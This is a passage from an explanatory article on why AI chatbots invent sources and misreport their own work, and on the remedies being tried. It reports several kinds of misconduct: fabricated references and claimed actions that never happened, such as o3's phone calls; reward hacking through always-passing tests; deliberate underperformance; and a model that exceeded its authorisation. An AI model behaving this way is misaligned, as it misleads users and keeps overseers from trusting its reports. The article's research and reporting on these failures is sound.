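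Something similar may have happened to o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) includes a test of social bias in which some questions don't supply enough information, so the right answer is "Unknown". GPT-4o chose "Unknown" on 97% of these questions and o1-preview on 63%. But the smaller o1-mini did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning training doesn't always have this effect.

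### Facts that rarely appear in print

Guessing would do little harm if models had usually learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why models often haven't, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

The account starts from the simpler task of labelling a statement as valid or as an error. A model that gives every possible text a probability can do this by labelling the more probable texts valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on the labelling task. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to label it well and will rarely misspell a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

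A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the number of such gaps. It uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this first stage of training. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to decline to answer.

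The theory fits o3's inventions about Fulbright alternates and the café, where written sources are scarce.

Rarity in the training text explains invented references much less well. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, journals index them and other papers cite them, so most appear in the training text many times. Models should therefore seldom get references wrong, yet they are notorious for hallucinating them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and suggest that a neural network may simply be worse than a database at storing titles. Khalifa and colleagues found that standard training neglects the link between a fact and its source, which supports this suggestion.

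A model may also invent a source because the right one doesn't exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions supporting a particular legal argument. If no court had accepted that argument, better recall would not have helped, because ChatGPT had to recognise that there were no such decisions.

The guessing explanation fits o3's claimed phone calls less well. Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing a birthday can earn more than declining to answer, because the guess might be right. But a claim to have telephoned a café had no chance of being true, so it would earn the same as declining. A test that checks only the final answer would neither penalise nor reward the story about the calls.

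Models also guess when guessing lowers their score. In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models before each question how much credit they would get for declining. When the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were evidently not choosing the best strategy for each test. If scoring causes the guessing, it does so by making guessing a habit during development, which then persists in conversations that nobody scores.

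### Graders that cannot check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. If the grader has the correct answer or can run the code, most invented answers score poorly. But many requests have no answer key, so a person or another language model judges whether the reply looks good. A reply with sources usually looks better than one without, even if the sources don't exist.

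Suppose a grader gives 1 point to an answer with sources, 0.6 to an honest answer without any, and 0 to an answer with a source it notices is invented. If the grader notices one invention in ten, answers with invented sources average 0.9 points, while honest answers get 0.6. Honest answers score higher on average only if the grader notices more than 40% of inventions.

A grader with a search engine might catch many invented journal articles, but it could hardly catch invented private conversations. Training with such a grader could therefore teach a model to prefer sources that nobody can look up. This would explain o3's invented private chats rather well, but outsiders can't test this explanation without knowing how OpenAI graded o3's answers in training.

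Several people have suggested a version of this explanation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, endorsed the theory that o3's odd hallucinations came from "softer verification functions", meaning graders that check less strictly than an answer key does. Mowshowitz quotes the remark, which is Lambert's opinion and not a finding. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a theoretical argument that rewarding long, confident answers over accurate ones pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. OpenAI wrote in the o1 card that training a model to satisfy users could make it overly agreeable or inaccurate.

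Some tests have the same weakness. Language models grade answers in four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, and these models may occasionally mark a wrong answer correct because it is a convincing bluff.

This explanation fits coding agents well. A model rewarded when its tests pass can either fix the program or write a test that always passes, and a grader that checks only the result rewards both. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Mowshowitz complains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote tests that just returned "true" and hid this from the user. The Replit agent's hardcoded test data looks similar, though nobody has published evidence about how its model learned to do this.

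Reasoning models receive a lot of this training, so if the explanation is right, we might expect them to invent more. Transluce's comparison supports this, since the o-series models more often falsely claimed to have used a code tool than the GPT models did. But in OpenAI's early tests of factual accuracy, o1-preview did better than GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it gave false answers to 44% of the short factual questions in one test, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, and that it guessed fewer wrong birthdays in another. OpenAI also received anecdotal reports that o1-preview hallucinated more, and testers found its detailed answers more convincing in some fields. A model could make fewer factual errors and still give more false accounts of its own work, because these tests don't cover those accounts.

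Models can invent sources without reasoning training. ChatGPT had already invented the AAAS study and *Varghese* by 2023, before OpenAI released any reasoning model. Those earlier models also learned from people's ratings of their answers, so weak grading could still have played a part. Weak grading seems less likely to explain the café calls, because a grader would know without checking that a chatbot hasn't telephoned anyone.

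### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Transluce suggested that o3 had lost access to its earlier reasoning. This could explain why, when a user challenges a false answer, the model writes an account of its work to fit that answer, since the conversation no longer contains the reasoning that produced it.

A guessing game shows the difficulty. A user asks the model to think of an animal, and the model picks an otter in its reasoning trace and replies that it is ready. If the software then deletes the trace, the conversation no longer contains any mention of the otter. The model can still answer "does it live in water?" and every later question consistently, then may announce that the animal was a beaver. The user would reasonably believe that the model had been thinking of a beaver from the start.

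OpenAI's guidance for developers describes discarding reasoning traces, but some newer Claude models keep them, so Transluce's explanation may be right about o3 but not apply to those models. Comparing the two companies' models wouldn't show whether the explanation is right, since they differ in many other ways.

The loss of earlier reasoning traces fits the later excuses in the prime-number exchange, where the tester was asking about work from previous turns. It can't explain o3's first claim to have tested the number, because o3 made that claim in the same turn as its reasoning and still had access to the trace, which contained no test result. The same is true of the phone calls, if o3 mentioned them in its first answer. The explanation also doesn't apply to ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real, because that model produced no reasoning trace.

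Discarding the trace leaves a model without a record of how it reached a figure, but doesn't explain why the model makes up a record. Like a person who can't remember, o3 could admit that it doesn't know.

### Descriptions borrowed from people

Language models learn to describe work from text written by people, who have bodies, colleagues and computers. Programmers write that they ran code on their laptops, and advisers write that an official told them something in private. When asked how it knows a fact, a model may give the kind of explanation a person would.

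Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, found a clear example in arithmetic. The researchers traced which internal features affected one another as the model answered, then altered some of them to check their findings. When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the total, while the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

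Claude added the numbers correctly but gave a wrong account of how it had done so. It had apparently learned to explain addition by reading people's explanations, which describe a different method from the one it uses. There is no sign that it could have described the real process and chose not to, so "lie" seems the wrong word.

This explanation accounts for the details of the inventions better than the other three do. The laptop, the clipboard, the phone calls, the weekend of reading and Grok's wait of 48 to 72 hours are things a person might truthfully mention. If reward were the only influence, we might expect inventions that suit an AI model better, such as a search it could have run.

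Imitation doesn't explain why some models do this more than others. OpenAI's GPT models also learned from human text, but they did it less than the o-series in Transluce's tests. The story about the laptop may come from imitation, while training may affect how often the model produces it. The evidence for imitation is also limited to simple sums in one model, and extending it to private conversations is an analogy, though a reasonable one.

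### The case for calling it lying

Lying is usually defined as stating something you believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Most publicly documented cases can't be shown to meet this definition, because they include only what the model told the user. A reasoning trace can show some of what came before the model's answer.

A user who posts as "0.005 Seconds" gave o3 a hard puzzle. According to the user, whom Mowshowitz quotes, o3 wrote in its reasoning trace that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user, and then did so. Most people would readily call the answer a lie if a person had written that in their notes.

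The evidence for this case is thin. The post appears without the puzzle, the trace or the answer, and ChatGPT normally shows users a summary of the trace, so the words may not be o3's own. Stephen McAleer of OpenAI replied, "We are working on it!", which acknowledges a problem but doesn't confirm the details. Another person asked the user, "Would you rather it hid that?" The question is fair, since nobody would have known about the plan if o3 hadn't written it down.

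In the o1 card, OpenAI documented a similar case much better. It ran o1-preview on about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts and used GPT-4o to look for deception in the traces and answers. In one conversation, o1-preview had already given a brownie recipe with a few references, and the user asked for more references. The trace included the words "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The answer then listed twelve references that did not exist. One was a recipe for fudgy brownies, supposedly from the website Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link and a description of the advice on the page.

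The prompts were artificial, so no real user was misled. But the answer would have deceived a real user, because the model had written in its trace that it could not retrieve real links. OpenAI called such cases "intentional hallucinations" and found that they mostly occurred when someone asked for references the model could not check without internet access.

In another example from the card, someone asked o1-preview for a word that matched six clues. In its trace, the model settled on "Magic", noted that this might be wrong and considered "Battle" and "Hope". Its answer gave "Magic" with supporting reasons and left out the doubt. This is closer to overconfidence than to fabrication, but here too the user got a different account from the one in the trace.

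OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any reason other than satisfying the request, which is reassuring for anyone worried about hidden goals. The brownie links could still have been a lie, because people also lie to please each other.

### Pattern, belief and indifference

A sceptic can reply that a trace is more text from the same model and doesn't directly show what the model believes. The model learned from many passages in which someone notes a difficulty and then works around it, and it may have continued that pattern without believing or intending anything. The brownie trace refers to "the model" and "the assistant" in the third person, as an author might when planning what a character will write. OpenAI cautioned that traces may not accurately reflect a model's reasoning.

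This reply works better against the word "belief" than against the word "plan". The sentence about plausible links came before the answer, and the answer did what the sentence described. If the sentence helped cause the links, it functioned as a plan, whatever else was happening inside the model. But we don't know whether it did, because the model might have invented the links anyway, as earlier models without traces often did.

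A different objection is that a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it. Someone who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 may still write 54 in a hurry, which is a mistake rather than a lie. Likewise, o3 would probably have answered correctly if asked whether it could make phone calls, but this doesn't show that it used that knowledge when it described calling the café. The objection is much weaker in the brownie case, because the model wrote the limitation in its trace just before giving an answer that ignored it.

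The word "plausible" could also mean that o1-preview may have been guessing at addresses that could well exist, as a person might type a half-remembered link. Its fault would then be not saying that the links were guesses. But the answer also described what was on the pages, and a guess about an address can't justify that.

What the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit may describe these cases better than lying does. In *On Bullshit*, he points out that a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter cares only whether a statement has the desired effect, and misleads people mainly about what he is up to. A list of references that only has to look right is a good example. o1-preview would have produced its list the same way whether or not one of the links happened to work.

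Anthropic's circuit study used Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" for one of its findings. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out, Claude wrote as if it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that it had. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce the steps.

Frankfurt's concept of bullshit still raises the question of whether models have minds, because not caring about the truth is also an attitude. But it is easier to apply to a model than lying is, because researchers can test whether an answer depends on the facts without deciding whether the model cares about them. By that standard, ChatGPT's statement that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" was probably bullshit, because nothing in the record suggests that ChatGPT would have answered differently if the case had been real.

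Calling the brownie links a lie is defensible, though "deception" is safer, and neither word fits Claude's account of its addition. A single verdict on whether chatbots lie would ignore this difference, so the evidence about each case matters more than the choice of word.

### Separating knowing falsehood from reconstruction

Someone with access to a model could learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time. There are four useful tests:

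- **Give back the missing record.** Ask the model how it reached an earlier answer, once with its old trace in the conversation and once without. If the false account disappears when the trace is there, the model was probably reconstructing. If the model can see that it ran no code and still claims that it did, reconstruction is a poor excuse.
- **Edit the plan.** Remove the sentence about plausible links from the trace and let the model continue from there. If it stops inventing references, the sentence was doing some work. If it invents them just as often, the sentence was closer to a commentary.
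- **Change what the user can check.** Tell the model that the user can see every tool call. A model that is hiding something has a reason to change its story, while one that is merely imitating a programmer does not. A change would not be conclusive, since the warning might also just remind the model to check.
- **Make honesty easy.** Tell the model that "I couldn't open the page" is a perfectly good answer. If the false claims stop, the model could recognise the problem and had been following a habit of giving complete answers. If they continue, it may not be using that information at all.

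These tests need many repetitions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Most also need access that only the developer has, at least for products that hide their traces.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true, so researchers who look inside a model would have to be careful about what they had detected. Some false answers draw on things the model has learned about the subject. For example, it may give the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace. Other false answers have no such basis. The researchers trained models to decline 1,000 questions that had produced baseless answers, but the models then declined only 28% of questions where the false answers drew on real knowledge. Even when trained directly on that kind of question,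 the models declined only 33% of new examples.

A lie detector built on these internal states could pass a confident mistake because it resembles recall. It could also flag an invented reference as unfamiliar, but that would not show that the model recognised it as false. To support a charge of lying, researchers would need to find an internal signal for "this is false" that works on new topics, and show that changing the signal changes the answer.

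In Davidad's case, where o3 claimed to have made phone calls, the full trace would be a much simpler place to start. If calls never appear in it, o3 may have added them as a person would when describing how they had checked something. If the trace shows o3 noting that it cannot make calls and then deciding to claim some anyway, the answer would be hard to describe as an innocent reconstruction.

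## What has reduced these failures

Developers can reward a model in training for admitting what it could not do, rather than claiming, for example, to have read a page that never loaded. OpenAI's figures show that this led to a large improvement, at least on tasks like those used in the training.

### Rewarding "I can't do this"

OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have, or were far too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled tools such as the web browser or made them return error codes. It also removed essential material, such as the image a question was about, from users' requests.

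OpenAI itself had broken the browser, so it knew that any account of what the browser had found was false. This avoids the problem of graders that cannot check an answer.

OpenAI then compared the model with o3 and reported the share of responses that were deceptive:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need a browser, with the browser broken | 61% | 11% |
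| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training. AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions that other researchers designed, is a better guide to whether the habit spreads. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3, a much smaller gain than on the earlier tests. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement on any of these tests.

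Training of this kind is most relevant to Guinzburg's broken links and Patel's blocked article, where the model never received the text. It might also have helped with o3's lost prime number, since o3 had no way to run code. It seems less relevant to the Fulbright question, where no tool had failed and o3 could give a reasonable-looking answer without one.

Some of the gains have not lasted. GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5 on missing images, though OpenAI had changed the test in between. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI found that the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on impossible coding tasks, stayed at about 9% with broken browsing tools, and fell from 11.8% to 5.4% on prompts like those that had drawn deceptive answers in the past. OpenAI says the coding rate rose because some tasks didn't match the code the model had been given, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from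 scratch. It calls this "arguably benign" because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. That is fair for those tasks, but the explanation doesn't cover the others.

The instructions a company gives the model also affect how often it deceives. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived substantially more often when its instructions read "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters" than when they read "Your goal is X". A business that tells its support bot that only one goal matters could undo some of the developer's work to reduce deception.

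### Confessions with their own reward

Another approach accepts that some answers will be deceptive and tries to get an honest report afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5's reasoning model, which works as follows:

1. The model answers the user as usual. Training rewards the answer for many things at once, including correctness, style and helpfulness.
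2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. The score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself.

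They also explain why the model wouldn't just learn to fool the grader that scores its confessions too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the first grader with a fake solution. Faking earns more reward on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its grader, an honest one earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model only has to point to the fake. The Replit agent's hardcoded test data, for example, would have been easy to point out and confirm.

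OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader for both answers and confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It didn't reliably count the words, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. During training, the grader got worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the confessions became more accurate. The model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

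Across all of OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

| | Model confessed to a hallucination | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **It had hallucinated** | 39.2% | 2.9% |
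| **It had not hallucinated** | 11% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the gap, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. But it also confessed after about 21% of answers that contained none, and roughly one confession in five was false.

False confessions would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where hallucinations are rarer than in these tests, which were designed to cause them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 everyday answers contain a hallucination. At the same rates, the model would confess to hallucinating in about 47 of those 50 and in about 196 of the other 950, so fewer than one confession in five would be correct. The rate of false confessions might well be lower on easier questions, but OpenAI would have to measure it before showing confessions to users as warnings.

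A confession also can't reveal an error that the model doesn't recognise. Suppose a model learned the wrong opening year for a bridge from its training text and gives that year in its answer. When it writes the confession, it checks the answer against the same wrong information and finds no conflict. Rewarding honesty can only bring out information the model already has. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from this kind of confusion or from ambiguous instructions.

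Confessions should therefore work better for false accounts of a model's own work than for factual mistakes. When o3 claimed to have telephoned a café, the conversation contained no calls, so a model trained to confess would have had good evidence that the claim was false. It would have had much less reason to confess to getting the date of Berthold Lasker's chess wrong.

Confessions also have an advantage over users asking a chatbot whether it made something up. According to Barak and colleagues, the model writes its confession with all the reasoning behind the original answer still available. By the time a user asks a follow-up question, the software may have deleted that reasoning. The method even worked for answers the model had produced without a reasoning trace.

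Getting models to confess their motives remains difficult. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to avoid a score high enough to prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess to what it is asked about and leave out something nobody thought to ask. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept that is useful for monitoring. It doesn't prevent false answers, so it doesn't help a user who never sees the confession.

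### Training for honesty and detecting lies

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared a wide range of methods for making the answer itself honest. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. They built five test settings. Two put Claude Sonnet 3.7, a publicly available model, under pressure to answer falsely, in one case by having it play a campaign worker talking to a voter. For the other three, they trained models to hide something, such as a secret instruction or their real ability at maths.

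The best method was to train the models on examples of honesty in unrelated situations. In one example, a model plays a car mechanic instructed to play down dangerous faults. It tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the model admits it was not.

This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The starting figure doesn't measure how often Claude lies in normal use, because the team chose questions that produced lies. In one setting, the team kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly under pressure, so the rate started at zero. The gains varied by setting. The best combination raised the rate to about 80% or more in three settings, but on a model with a hidden goal, honesty training alone reached only 36%.

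Lie detection was harder to improve. Asking a model whether a given answer was false scored 0.82 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. This means roughly that, given one lie and one honest answer, the model would rate the lie as more suspicious 82% of the time. Honesty training and prompting raised the score to 0.88. More complex methods that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse.

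An obvious weakness of these tests is that three of the five models lied because researchers had trained them to. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this by using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models often give false answers but occasionally correct ones, which suggests they have the information.

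The team had a model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, kept the 100 that produced the least accurate answers, and used 90 of them for the final test. It compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked by another. Three methods worked best:

- training the model on general examples of honesty
- showing it 16 earlier questions with truthful answers
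- removing the usual chat format and having the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one

In the clearest result, a small Qwen model produced 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question before honesty training and 73% after it. None of the training examples dealt with the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. The second and third methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers.

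Some of this improvement probably has little to do with honesty. Training on ordinary chat examples also helped, as did filling the conversation with unrelated questions, perhaps because both disrupted the censorship. This limits what we can infer from the result about the cases in public use. These methods recover information that a model has but withholds. If o3 never learned what share of Fulbright alternates get funding, honesty training could at most have led it to admit that it didn't know.

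Both studies found that a model was better at judging an answer when the researchers quoted it as a piece of text than when they asked a follow-up question in the same conversation. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the small Qwen model directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

### Showing what the software did

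Besides notices of pages that failed to open, the most useful displays are links from each claim to the passage the tool retrieved and a readable log of tool calls. If the accounts of the recorded cases are right, each of the three would have given at least one user a warning:

| Recorded failure | Display | What the user would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's comments on Guinzburg's essays | Notice of failed pages | Links that had not opened |
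| ChatGPT's citation of *Varghese* | Links to passages | No retrieved text behind the case |
| o3's private chats about Fulbright | Links to passages | No retrieved text, though this wouldn't show whether the figure was right |
| o3's phone calls to the café | Tool log | No calls |
| Claude's unsaved files | Tool log | No command that wrote a file |
| Grok's review queue | Tool log | No submission to Grokipedia |

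This argument rests on individual cases, and a warning only works if people notice it. A company could measure the effect by showing the displays to a random half of its users, planting a few known errors, and counting how many each half reported.

Users most need a log when the model can tell that they don't have one. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results it knew the user could not verify. But a log entry doesn't prove that the model did useful research. OpenAI tracks a type of deception it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it found in GPT-5.1. A display that showed only "1 tool used" would make such an answer look better supported than it was.

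Links have a similar limit, because a real page can fail to support the claim attached to it, as the LessWrong commenter who used o3 for literature reviews found. Linking to a passage instead of a whole page makes this quicker to discover, but someone still has to read the passage. For example, a chatbot might write that tomatoes need eight hours of sun a day and link to a sentence reporting that tomatoes grew faster in a sunny greenhouse than in a shaded one. That sentence doesn't mention eight hours. An exact-match search can't check a paraphrase like this. That would normally take another language model, which could make the same mistake.

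Displays also do nothing to limit damage, which takes changes like Replit's separation of test data from real data.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide not to release a model that misreports its work. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The decision did not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which was already available.

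OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more mildly that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

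So false reporting was one of two main reasons, and we can't tell from these accounts whether it would have been enough alone. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure that month, after admitting that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The reports contain no deception rates, so outsiders can't compare the model with GPT-6 Astra or work out what standard it failed.

The decision still marks a change from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 even though Transluce had found a pre-release version falsely claiming to have run code. Holding a model back is the only remedy that fully protects the public from that model's false reports, but it depends on tests finding the problem. In an update to GPT-6 Astra's system card that September, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

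Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It plans to investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI took broadly the same approach with GPT-5, and the results were good on tasks like those in the training and more modest on others.

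### A checking procedure for users

Even with these remedies, users can't assume that a source is real or that a job is done. Checking everything would take too long, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would cause serious problems if they were wrong.

1. **Ask for a locator.** This is anything precise enough for a stranger to find the source, such as a page number, a paragraph, a timestamp or a file path. "Private chats" has none. A claim without a locator may still be true, but it should count as unsourced.
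2. **Open it outside the chat.** The page cited for *Varghese* belongs to a different case.
3. **Find the passage that supports the claim.** Search the page for the figure or the quotation, then read the sentences around it. A source on the right subject is not enough.
4. **If the claim is about an action, look for its result.** Open the saved file, run the test or check that the correction appears in the queue.
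5. **Treat the model's assurance as no evidence.** This applies to "I have verified this" and also to an apology, since a chatbot may confess to an error in an answer that was right.
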